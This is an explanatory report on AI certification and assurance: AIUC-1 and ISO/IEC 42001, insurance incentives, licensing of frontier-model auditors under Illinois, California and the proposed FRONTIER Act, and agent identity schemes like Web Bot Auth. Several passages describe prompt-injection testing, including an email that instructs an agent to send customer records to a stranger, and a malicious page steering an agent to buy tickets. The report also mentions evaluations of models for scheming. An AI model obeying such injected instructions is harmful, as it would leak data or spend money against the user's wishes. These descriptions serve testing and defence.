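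Holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates include Anthropic, IBM (for its Granite models), the software company UiPath and Singapore's Changi Airport. A frontier developer and an airport can both be certified without managing similar risks, because auditors judge each by procedures that suit its own use of AI. Companies also describe certification in broad terms. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG (2026) mentioned its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate while announcing an AIUC-1 certificate that it said reinforced its "leadership in trusted and governed AI". An audit of procedures is evidence that a firm governs its AI, but customers still have to decide whether to trust the AI.

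### AIUC-1: attacks on a working agent

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann, according to Fortune (2025). Its standard has more than 50 requirements in six areas, as the cybersecurity executive Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. The society requirements cover misuse such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

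According to the audit firm Schellman, AIUC-1 certification has three stages. AIUC first helps the company fix gaps in its policies and safeguards. It then attacks the agent to see whether it leaks data, makes things up or takes actions it shouldn't. Finally, an audit firm examines the evidence and decides whether the company meets the standard. The process takes roughly 4 to 10 weeks, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a glossary entry by Fin, which makes customer-service agents. The certificate lasts 12 months, but the agent must undergo new technical tests at least every three months.

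One kind of test uses prompt injection, which means hiding an instruction in text that the agent will read, such as an email telling it to send customer records to a stranger. Mindgard reports that the library holds more than 5,000 scenarios, though many are variations on one type of attack. KPMG's platform went through more than 900 tests.

AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist said on *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that some kinds of attack succeed up to 25% of the time in the first round of testing, and that fixes often cut the rate by 90%. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, has invested in AIUC. If fixes cut a 25% success rate to 2.5%, and each attempt succeeded independently at that rate, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The fixes are clearly worthwhile, but a certified agent can still be unsafe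 against a persistent attacker.

Labenz described a study in which human attackers eventually defeated every defence by adapting to it. Kvist replied that AIUC adds new attacks to its quarterly tests, but conceded that anyone can breach any system with enough effort. He said the amount of testing needed depends on how much assurance the market will pay for.

TRUSTe also defended its seal by pointing to the changes its members had to make. AIUC has a better version of that argument because it retests the product after the changes. For a customer who wants to know how an agent currently behaves, a test from last month is more useful than a promise to follow a policy.

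The two certificates differ in who checks what.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the check | A company's procedures for AI | A particular agent and its safeguards |
| Who issues the certificate | Competing certification bodies | AIUC alone |
| Who approves the auditors | Accreditation bodies | AIUC |
| Repeat checks | Yearly audits | Technical tests every three months, yearly audits |
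| Reported price | $15,000 to $50,000 or more for the first audit | Five to six figures a year |

One advantage of AIUC's monopoly on testing is that a company that dislikes its results can't get the same certificate from a more lenient tester, whereas an ISO applicant can try another certification body. AIUC-1 applicants can still shop around for the other half of the examination, because they choose their auditor. Schellman's competitors for that work include BSI, which advertises audits of operational controls under the scheme in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, and Sensiba, which has provisional approval while it completes an audit under observation. Zeltser warns that competition for repeat business could make auditors less thorough with the paperwork.

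### Who fails, and who finds out

The 25% failure rate applies to attacks, not applicants, and the founders didn't say what share of applicants AIUC refuses. Outright refusals may be rare, because AIUC compares a company with the standard before quoting a price and then helps it meet the requirements. A company far from ready learns early that the work will be expensive, and may never sign a contract. ISO applicants can also fix problems and try again. Under both schemes, outsiders can't tell a careless company that gave up from one that never applied.

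This can still separate careful companies from careless ones if the careless ones have more work to do. Dattani said that AIUC's largest customer needed only a few hours from its staff, while a company with two or three employees needed hands-on help. That difference fits Spence's condition only in part, because some of it may reflect how many people each company had available to write policies and collect evidence, rather than how careful the company already was.

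Mindgard found no public rule on how long a company has to fix the problem after a certified agent fails a quarterly test, or on when the company loses its certificate. If AIUC allowed several months, customers could see a valid certificate on an agent that had just failed. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit organisation, announced in June that it would add AIUC-1 to its public registry of certified providers, which lets customers confirm that a certificate is genuine. Customers would learn more from a record of suspensions and failed tests.

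AIUC-1 usually covers specific products, but a badge in a website's footer can easily seem to cover the whole company. Zeltser adds that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the company decides what to submit, including which tools and data the agent can use. In a headline, KPMG called itself the "first Big Four firm" with an AIUC-1 certified capability, and in the text below it wrote that KPMG itself had achieved certification. The certificate covers one platform, aIQ Capture, and tells customers nothing about KPMG's other AI tools.

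Like KPMG, other companies claim to be the first of their kind to get the certificate. Fieldguide (2026) says it was the first AI platform for audit and advisory work to do so, and according to *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026), BlackLine was the first "agentic financial operations platform". Companies can define these categories as narrowly as they like, but the claims make commercial sense if, as on eBay, scarcity makes a badge more valuable.

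Two certified agents can also perform differently. Kvist said that much of the standard concerns disclosure, so that a hospital and a shop can each decide what level of risk they accept. That is sensible, but it means the useful information is in the report rather than the badge. Both Fin and Zeltser advise customers to read the report and check its scope, but customers who only ask whether a supplier "has SOC 2" are unlikely to do so.

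In October 2026 AIUC announced a joint certification with the AICPA, the accountants' institute that governs SOC 2. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*), so customers could learn about a supplier's general security and its agent's behaviour together. But testing an agent with simulated attacks can't reveal whether an accountant tested the supplier's other controls, which was the problem alleged at Delve. If the supplier still chooses and pays that accountant, the conflict of interest remains.

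### How people respond to labels on AI

For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about labels showing that an AI system had passed an audit. The labels increased people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. In the interviews, labels could address worries about privacy and data protection more easily than worries about how well a model performed.

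The study shows that labels can influence people, which gives even a careless company a reason to buy one. It doesn't show that people trust a strict label more than a lenient one. Its participants were members of the public, whereas AIUC-1 is mainly for corporate customers, who can ask for the full report and employ someone who understands it. Many may not do so, as with SOC 2 reports.

### A fee sorts companies by size

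A $100,000 certificate costs 0.001% of a year's revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion and 10% for a start-up that takes in $1 million. Suppose that, before the fee, it would add $20 million to any large developer's profit and $60,000 to a careful start-up's. Without a real check, even careless large developers would buy the certificate and show it to customers, while the careful start-up would go without one.

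Raising the fee can't help customers tell careful companies from careless ones. Large companies gain the same amount from the certificate whether they are careful or careless, so any fee that deters one kind deters the other, and small companies drop out long before that. AIUC charges less for smaller products and companies, which makes the certificate more affordable but doesn't separate careful companies from careless ones of the same size. Only the examination can do that, and an examination of paperwork may favour companies that can afford staff to produce it.

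Developers can send signals that cost more than a fee. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes four kinds. A developer can tie its hands with a public promise that would be costly to break. It can take on sunk costs, which it pays at the start and won't recover, or commit to paying in instalments over time. It can also accept reducible costs, which it pays upfront but can later offset through its conduct.

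A certification fee is a small sunk cost, and quarterly tests are closer to a cost paid in instalments. Neither is necessarily more expensive for a careless developer than for a careful one, but a commitment that ties the developer's hands can be. Suppose a developer signs contracts that oblige it to pay customers $50 million if it releases a model that fails a specified test. A developer that expects to pass, or to hold back a failing model, takes little risk compared with one that intends to release the model even if it fails. Customers can use the promise to distinguish between them only if somebody independent runs the test and customers can enforce the contract.

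Imbrie and colleagues give the example of Anthropic, which gave up an early commercial lead by delaying the release of its chatbot Claude. They note that the signal went largely unnoticed because Anthropic explained the delay in the middle of a long document. Toner, a co-author, was on the board of Anthropic's competitor OpenAI when the report appeared.

### Insurance against a false pass

AIUC's founders think insurance can correct the conflict of interest in certification paid for by the client. Labenz asked how they would avoid repeating the failure of the credit rating agencies. Kvist answered that Moody's had no direct financial stake in the accuracy of its ratings beyond its reputation. AIUC would have such a stake, because it also arranges insurance for AI agents and would earn less if those agents caused large losses.

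Kvist cites two precedents for this idea. Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company, founded in Philadelphia in 1752, set rules for safer buildings and inspected houses. The UL mark on electrical products grew out of a laboratory that insurers funded. An insurer that pays for fires has a reason to find out what causes them and to refuse to cover houses that are likely to burn.

This incentive can work even when customers never learn that a certificate was false, unlike the threat to reputation in Strausz's model. An insurer learns about covered losses directly, because policyholders file claims. It also has a reason to record what went wrong, which could improve the next version of the standard.

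How strong the incentive is depends on how much of the loss reaches the certifier. A certifier that cares only about money, and ignores its reputation, will refuse a false pass when

s × d × L > m,

where m is its profit from the certificate, L is what the insurance would pay after an incident, d is the extra chance of an incident that the premium doesn't allow for, and s is the certifier's share of the loss.

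Suppose a certifier earns $50,000 from a certificate, a false pass raises the chance of an incident by two percentage points, and the insurance policy would pay $5 million for an incident. The false pass then adds $100,000 in expected losses. A certifier that bore all of that loss would refuse to give the false pass. One that bore a fifth would still gain $30,000 after its $20,000 share of the loss. If the policy paid no more than $1 million, even a certifier that bore the whole loss would gain by passing the agent.

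AIUC appears to bear only a share of the losses. It isn't a licensed insurer, according to Mindgard, which names Beazley as one of the companies providing the insurance. Dattani said that these insurers would pay AIUC according to their profits on the policies, so it could earn little or nothing after heavy losses. But AIUC doesn't pay the claims itself, so once losses have wiped out its commission for a year, another false pass costs it nothing more that year. Its main worry would then be that insurers would stop working with it and put it out of business, which was Kvist's other point.

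Certification and insurance are also separate purchases. If a certified company buys no insurance, L is zero in the formula, and AIUC has only its reputation to lose from a false pass. If the company does buy insurance, AIUC could still protect itself by raising the premium instead of refusing the certificate. A company with a risky agent would then pay more for insurance but show customers the same badge as a company with a safe one, so customers might learn more from the premium than from the badge.

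AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and arranges the insurance. Zeltser reports that the security researcher Zack Korman argues this creates conflicts of interest at every step. For example, strict requirements reduce losses but also discourage companies from buying certificates and policies. Dattani acknowledged that insurers don't want requirements so onerous that nobody buys. The insurer that pays the claims could check AIUC's work by repeating some of the tests itself.

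### Losses that insurance leaves out

Three big insurers, AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American, have asked regulators to let them limit their liability for claims arising from AI, according to a Financial Times report cited by S&P Global. This creates demand for specialists such as AIUC, but their policies can have exclusions too. An insurer doesn't lose money from a false pass if the resulting harm falls outside the policy, or if the victims can't show what caused it.

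Policies also have limits. Armilla AI, another company that combines certification with insurance, announced a limit of $25 million. S&P Global notes that in September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit, which is 60 times Armilla's limit. An insurer with a $25 million limit has a reason to prevent accidents, but no financial reason to care whether one costs $30 million or $3 billion.

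Rare disasters are a further problem because they take so long to show up in the record. An agent with a 1% yearly chance of causing one has a 90% chance of going ten years without one. If the true risk is 2%, the chance is still 82%. A certifier could underestimate the risk by half and collect commissions for a decade before a claim proved it wrong. Many agents also depend on the same few underlying models, so one flaw could lead many policyholders to file claims at once.

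Kvist accepted that nobody yet knows how AI losses are distributed. He pointed to nuclear power, where the American government requires operators to carry insurance and, by his account, takes on losses above about $15 billion. Private insurers cover the losses below that, so they still have a reason to inspect plants and enforce good practice. A similar arrangement would be useful for AI, since many precautions against small accidents also make large ones less likely. But insurers may gain little from requiring protection against rare, deliberate misuse, because it may do little to reduce everyday claims.

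Compulsory insurance would close one of these gaps, because a developer couldn't decline the policy and keep its certificate. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* uses oil tankers to show how powerful such a requirement can be. Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to have liability insurance, so when insurers withdrew it from ships carrying Iranian oil, Iran's exports plummeted. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance for AI developers as an alternative to letting them pick their own safety auditors. Insurers would then risk their own capital on each assessment. But developers could still shop for the insurer with the easiest requirements, and a low minimum for coverage would leave the largest losses uninsured.

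## Private auditors for frontier AI: who pays them and who licenses them

An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to check AI developers carefully, but most lawmakers want private auditors to check the developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Outsiders cannot judge an auditor any better than they can judge a developer, so some governments plan to have a licensing body give credentials to the auditors who vouch for developers.

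A developer may buy a pass from a lenient auditor, and an auditor may get its licence from a body that barely examines it. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all developers are careful. A sound auditor passes 90% of careful developers and 10% of careless ones, while a lenient auditor passes everyone. If every licensed auditor is sound, a reader can be 90% confident that a developer with a pass is careful. If one licensed auditor in five is lenient and developers get their auditors at random, that confidence falls to 77%. If careless developers all choose a lenient auditor while careful ones still get theirs at random, it falls to 48%, slightly below the 50% a reader would have without audits. There are so few frontier developers that one lenient firm might audit every careless one.

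### Evaluators that work without a licence

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that tests what frontier models can do and what risks they pose. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR relies on donations and refuses any from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. According to its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, it has not accepted payment from these companies for running evaluations.

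METR depends on the companies it assesses for access to their models and free use of them, which it also needs for its own research. A company that disliked an assessment could refuse access the next time. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflicts it cannot remove.

Readers can also mistake an evaluator's involvement for evidence that the model passed. METR did its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under a confidentiality agreement, with no right to tell outsiders what it found. It also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* warns against considering METR to have "audited" either model.

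Apollo Research tests whether AI models scheme, meaning they pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. Philanthropy paid for much of its early work, including a grant of about $2.2 million described in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support*. In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and cited growing demand for its research and evaluations (Apollo Research, 2026). It also set up a separate team to build products, starting with software that monitors AI agents. If a developer that Apollo evaluates also bought this software, Apollo would have more income to lose by criticising that developer, as Arthur Andersen had with Enron. Separate teams reduce that problem, but the money still goes to the same company. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*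 commits Apollo to help prevent a "race to the bottom" in evaluation quality.

In 2026 Apollo Research announced a pilot that would give it unusually close access to one developer, with six of its staff working inside OpenAI for four months. That September, Apollo argued that outside evaluators need the same access as employees, because some recent problems arose long before a model was finished and testing the final version could not have caught them. It also wants evaluators to publish their assessments. The argument for earlier access is strong, but evaluators may find it harder to be critical when they spend months beside the people they assess and depend on the developer to invite them back.

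Other evaluators do charge developers. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, charges companies market rates where practical so that its donors don't subsidise them, as it explains in *We are committed to transparency*. This is reasonable, since rich companies can afford to pay for their own tests. Epoch AI's *Support Us* lists paid work including model evaluations for xAI in 2025 and a small pilot for Anthropic in 2024. Publishing a list of clients lets readers allow for possible bias but doesn't remove it.

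### Illinois: compulsory audits of a developer's own promises

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. The requirement takes effect in January 2028 and covers developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The developer chooses and pays its auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the audit's result.

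The developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, and the auditor checks whether the developer followed it. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes this as confirming that companies comply with "their own standards". A developer with a weak plan could therefore pass by following it, much as a website with an intrusive privacy policy could hold a TRUSTe seal.

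Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" but appears to have no licensing scheme for them. Officials may also struggle to check the auditors' work. The developer must publish the report and send it to the state, but can redact it first, and no state body has an explicit right to the full version, according to DLA Piper (2026). The developer can also stop auditors from copying documents or taking notes, which would make it harder to establish later what they examined. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the law.

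### California: how a legal shield became a piece of evidence

The original 2025 version of California's SB 813 offered a much larger reward for passing. The state's attorney general would have designated private certifiers, and a certificate would have given a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage, except where the misconduct was intentional. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software, puts its cars on the road anyway and kills a pedestrian. The victim's family could not have successfully sued the company or the software's developer.

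The committee feared that certifiers would compete for clients by lowering their standards. It also found weaknesses in the state's supervision, since each certifier would have audited its own independence and the attorney general could not have changed a certifier's plans. The bill's sponsor, the AI policy organisation Fathom, told the committee that probably only a handful of organisations were qualified to become certifiers, and that it was one of them. An organisation that helps design a licence it hopes to hold has a reason to favour requirements it can meet.

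Supporters, including a group of academics, argued that independent experts could update standards faster than a government agency. The scheme was voluntary, so developers needed a reason to join, and the committee thought that customers' trust might be enough. The Consumer Attorneys of California said that courts could already take good safety standards into account, and that victims should not lose their rights if a certifier's standards were poor.

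State Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, agreed to replace the complete defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which victims could try to rebut. Later drafts dropped the presumption too (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The governor signed the bill on 9 September 2026. The final text makes an audit that follows the state's standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

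The law lets auditors apply to become "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), a designation for those with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. California's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria. Developers don't have to hire an IVO. An IVO may charge the developer a market rate but may not accept payment that depends on its findings. The agency must also set out how it will suspend or remove an IVO, on grounds that include conflicts of interest, false statements and poor records.

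A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, anyone selling audits of compliance with California's AI laws must register, pay a yearly fee and display a registration number in advertisements, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The agency can remove auditors who break independence rules. But registration seems to require auditors to supply information, not pass a test of skill, so the number is closer to an identity credential than a quality credential. Customers who see the number may assume that the state has approved the auditor's work. At a hearing on an earlier draft, a witness for the California Chamber of Commerce warned that a register without clear standards "will breed distrust", Citizen Portal reports.

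The enacted version is also weaker on one point than the earlier draft, which would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The enacted version bars them only from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit.

The register may give the state a financial conflict of its own. The agency estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If fees had to cover the full cost and 50 auditors registered, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The agency would then lose a fee each time it removed an auditor from the register.

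### The FRONTIER Act: a federal licence

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 to create a national licensing scheme. The bill was still before a House committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. It would require large developers to undergo a yearly compliance audit like the one in Illinois. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to hire an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department.

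The licensed IVO would judge whether the developer's safety plan was good enough, not only whether the developer had followed it. That would close the gap in the Illinois law, but it requires a difficult judgement. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest auditors could easily disagree about that, and a developer that chooses its own auditor can pick the more optimistic one, as sellers of complex securities did with credit ratings.

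The IVO would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer therefore couldn't hide a bad result, as the rating agencies' clients could. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would also give officials access to the full report on request. A pass would not protect the developer from lawsuits.

Fathom supports the bill because competing IVOs could improve their methods and the government could revoke the licences of those that do poor work. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes the bill's flexibility, since Congress would not have to write technical standards into law. Both arguments depend on auditors competing on expertise rather than leniency.

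The bill would stop states from imposing their own audit requirements on frontier developers. If Congress passed it soon, the Illinois audits might never begin.

### Other ways to organise the audits

The idea of licensing private regulators predates these bills. In 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. A government would set the outcomes it wanted and require developers to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. The regulators would compete on how they achieved those outcomes, and the government could revoke the licence of any that failed to achieve them.

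The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, has no such licence. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, with exceptions that include developers that have searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. Following the code helps a developer show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, but does not make it immune from lawsuits.

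The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit, has proposed four assurance levels for frontier audits. At the lowest, auditors do limited work in a fixed period and rely heavily on what the developer tells them. At the highest, they monitor the developer continuously and can detect attempts to deceive them. If audits reported a level rather than just a pass, readers could distinguish a brief review from a thorough investigation, but somebody would still have to check that the auditor had done the work.

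In all these schemes, the developer normally chooses and pays the auditor. The schemes differ in what the developer gains and who can punish a bad auditor.

| Scheme | Status in late 2026 | What a pass brings the developer | Who can revoke the auditor's licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Evidence of compliance | Apparently no licence |
| California SB 813 | Law, with criteria due by 2028 | Evidence in a lawsuit | Government Operations Agency |
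| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Evidence of compliance | Commerce Department |
| Regulatory markets | Proposal | Evidence of compliance | The government |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary code | Help in showing compliance | No licence |
| Assurance levels | Proposal | No legal benefit | No licence |

### What happens when a pass protects against lawsuits

Under the first version of California's SB 813, passing an audit would have given developers some protection in negligence cases. That protection would have been far more valuable to careless developers than to careful ones, who would win most of those cases anyway.

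Suppose, with invented figures, that taking proper care costs a developer $10 million a year. A careful developer has a 1% chance each year of an accident that does $500 million of damage, and its victims have a 10% chance of winning in court. A careless developer has a 4% chance of such an accident, and its victims have an 80% chance of winning. On average, the careful developer pays $0.5 million a year in damages and the careless one pays $16 million.

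The next table shows what each option costs if a lenient auditor passes every client. It assumes that treating an audit as evidence cuts victims' chance of winning in court by a tenth, and that a presumption of due care halves it.

| Legal effect of a pass | Staying careless | Taking care |
|---|---|---|
| None | $16 million | $10.5 million |
| Relevant evidence | $14.4 million | $10.45 million |
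| Presumption of due care | $8 million | $10.25 million |
| Complete defence | $0 | $10 million |

When a pass has little or no legal effect, the developer saves money by taking care, even if its auditor would pass it regardless. But staying careless and getting a false pass saves it $2.25 million a year under the presumption and $10 million under the complete defence, compared with doing the work and earning an honest pass. The developer could share some of those savings with the auditor through a higher fee or an extra contract.

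The result changes if the auditor is strict and passes only careful developers. Under a complete defence, the developer then pays $10 million with a pass or $16 million without one, so it takes care. A legal defence can therefore reward safety, but only if the auditor is honest, and it also gives careless developers more reason to corrupt the auditor.

### Would losing a licence keep auditors honest?

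The risk of losing its licence may not deter an auditor from selling a false pass, although supporters of licensing reply that an auditor won't risk its whole business for one client. Suppose an auditor earns a profit of $500,000 a year from each of five clients and values its licence at five years' profit, or $12.5 million. If a false pass comes to light only after an accident, the careless developer in the last example has a 4% chance of exposing it each year. The auditor's expected loss is then $500,000 a year, much less than the false pass is worth to the developer under either kind of shield.

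Government checks could make the threat stronger. Inspectors in Gujarat repeated one reading in five. If officials repeated the same share of audits and always recognised a false pass, the yearly chance of exposure would rise to about 23%, and the auditor's expected loss would be $2.9 million. That is more than the $2.25 million at stake under the presumption but less than the $10 million under the complete defence. To outweigh the $10 million, officials would have to repeat about four audits in five. Reducing the legal reward, as California did, is much cheaper than repeating audits.

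The FRONTIER Act would let officials order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, but would not require them to repeat any particular share of assessments. Congress's auditors would also report each year on how independent the IVOs were. In California, IVOs would send the state a yearly summary of their methods and any relevant changes in their funding. The summary could reveal a conflict of interest, but could not show whether an IVO had wrongly given a pass.

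The FRONTIER Act would also require officials to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable precautions. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. This would give auditors a good reason to report problems, but it may also tempt them to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves, which would make serious warnings harder to find.

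The threat of revocation is weaker when there are few auditors. If only two firms could assess the largest developers, revoking one firm's license would leave the other with a monopoly and perhaps more work than it could do, so officials might prefer to overlook a mistake.

### Making auditors pay for their mistakes

Victims could also sue the auditor. In the example, a careless developer's accidents cause an average of $20 million of damage a year, so an auditor that had to pay a tenth of the damage would expect to lose $2 million a year by passing that developer. But its share of a single $500 million accident would be $50 million, which would bankrupt an uninsured auditor that makes $2.5 million a year.

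The FRONTIER Act takes the opposite approach and protects licensed IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they have assessed. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries, but not property losses, caused by an IVO's wilful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence". Immunity may persuade more firms to enter a market where a single claim could ruin them, but it also removes a reason to be careful. Their main remaining incentive would be the risk of losing their licence or reputation.

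### Finding enough people who can do the work

Few people can both assess a frontier model and conduct a formal audit. Latham & Watkins exp
 the Illinois requirements to leave developers with a small pool of candidates, because financial auditors often lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers often lack audit experience. In a letter about AB 1405, four industry groups called the AI auditing system "virtually non-existent", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). These groups opposed the bill and had an interest in delay, but the FRONTIER Act also allows for a shortage, since its duty to hire an IVO would begin only a year after the government licensed one that could take on a client.

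Developers' fees could help build the auditing profession. Barnes explains that METR must compete with AI companies for staff, who need to understand increasingly complicated safety arguments. Donations have supported METR so far but might not pay for repeated audits of every large developer.

Auditors don't need to get this money from the clients they assess. Anthropic has proposed government funding or a common pool, so that evaluators don't depend financially on any one developer, but the developer would still engage its own evaluator. The Gujarat model would require a public body to assign the auditors as well as pay them. The industry should be able to afford this. If frontier developers had combined revenue of $100 billion a year, a 0.1% levy would raise $100 million, enough to employ 200 specialists at $500,000 each.

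## Identity credentials for deployed AI agents

An online shop needs to know which AI agent it is dealing with, whom the agent acts for and who is responsible if something goes wrong. The shop can't learn from an audit of a frontier developer whether the agent filling a basket works for a customer or for a thief with stolen card numbers.

Visa's chief product officer, Forestell (2025), explains in *From bot to buyer* that retailers spent decades tuning their fraud systems to catch visitors that don't look human. Retailers now lose paying customers if they block every program, but they let in fraudsters if they admit them all. Visa counted 25% more transactions started by malicious bots over six months, and 40% more in the United States, though it also offers a remedy for the problem.

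### Proposals for identifying an agent

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving an ID to each "instance" of an AI system, roughly one chat session. The model's name isn't enough, because two copies of the same model behave differently if their users give them different instructions or an attacker hijacks one. The ID would be a unique string with attached information, such as safety certificates, past incidents or the company running the system.

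In one scenario from Chan and colleagues, a fraudster's agent creates many sub-agents, perhaps at several AI companies, and has each one make scam calls. If the telephone company records each caller's ID, and each ID links to the agent that created that caller, the police can trace the calls to one user. Chan and colleagues admit that police could often do this with internet addresses, only more slowly, and that the fraudster could use a system without IDs. To prevent that, the telephone company would have to refuse callers without an ID.

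A site can rely on an ID only if nobody has altered it in transit, the stated issuer issued it, it belongs to the agent presenting it, and the site trusts the issuer. Cryptography can establish the first three conditions. Chan and colleagues leave aside the fourth, as well as whether the information attached to the ID is correct. Even honest issuers can provide incorrect information. For example, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described its safety testing.

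An ID doesn't show that anyone authorised the agent to spend money. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to prove authorisation, based on the technology that already lets a calendar app read somebody's flight bookings. The user logs in to an identity provider and registers the agent there. She then signs a delegation token, a digital note that names her and the agent, lists what the agent may do, and gives either an expiry date or an address where sites can check whether she has cancelled it. An airline that receives the token can check it against the user's and the agent's records before selling a ticket.

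The limits in the token matter because a hijacked agent still has its valid credentials. If a malicious web page tricks the agent into trying to buy ten tickets, ordinary software can enforce a spending limit that the agent would ignore. But the chain is only as reliable as the identity at its start, which South and colleagues say could be a more robust digital identity or just an email account. With just an email account, the airline would have strong proof that the agent acts for someone with that account, but not of who that person is.

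### Web Bot Auth: a signature on every request

Web Bot Auth is a simpler scheme that companies already use. Its latest specification, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), is still a working draft. Meunier works for Cloudflare, which carries and protects the traffic of millions of websites, and Major works for Google.

Programs have long sent a name when they request a web page, but any program can use any name. Under Web Bot Auth, an agent's operator publishes a cryptographic key at a web address it controls and keeps a matching secret key, which the agent uses to sign each request. The signature covers the requested site's name, the times when the signature becomes valid and expires, and normally the address of the published key. The site fetches the published key and checks the signature. It can then recognise the operator, and limit or block it, even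 if the operator moves to other machines.

A valid signature proves only that the caller holds a key published at that address. According to the draft, it does not show "whether the Agent is benign". A fraudster can publish a key and sign every request correctly, just as the phishers who obtained website certificates did control their domains. A missing signature is not evidence against a caller either, since most requests, including those from people, have none.

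The protocol has no fee, and an operator can put several keys at different addresses on one domain, each a separate identity, so a new identity costs almost nothing. The draft acknowledges that an agent can abandon one address and set up another, but accepts this because the protocol is for honest programs that want sites to recognise them.

It also provides no way to revoke a stolen key. The operator can delete the key from its site, but other sites may keep accepting it until their saved copies expire. Somebody who captures a signed request can sometimes reuse it. The simplest permitted signature covers the site's name but not the page or the content of the request, so a thief could attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. Agents can prevent reuse by adding a random number to each signature, provided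 the site keeps a record of the numbers already used.

### "Verified" at Cloudflare

Cloudflare judges a bot's conduct as well as checking its signature. According to Cloudflare's *Verified bots*, a verified bot must identify itself honestly, through Web Bot Auth or an older method, and must not abuse its access. It must also keep its request rate reasonable and obey each site's published instructions for automated visitors. Operators apply through an online form, and the application instructions list no fee. Cloudflare removes bots that break the rules, such as those whose traffic doesn't match their stated purpose.

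The label is therefore partly an identity credential and partly a quality credential. Cloudflare is well placed to issue it because it carries the traffic of the sites these bots visit, so it can monitor their behavior every day. TRUSTe, by contrast, had to schedule reviews to check whether members still complied, and it skipped many of those reviews. Cloudflare also has less reason to be lenient than an auditor whose clients are the credential holders, because its paying customers for bot protection are the websites that rely on the label.

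The arrangement has weaknesses. Agent Community, a website about AI agents, complains that the list is centralised and that Cloudflare requires a minimum volume of traffic and removes inactive bots. A careful new agent with few users may therefore fail to qualify. Cloudflare also lists its own browser service, Browser Run, among its verified bots, which makes it both the issuer and the holder of the credential.

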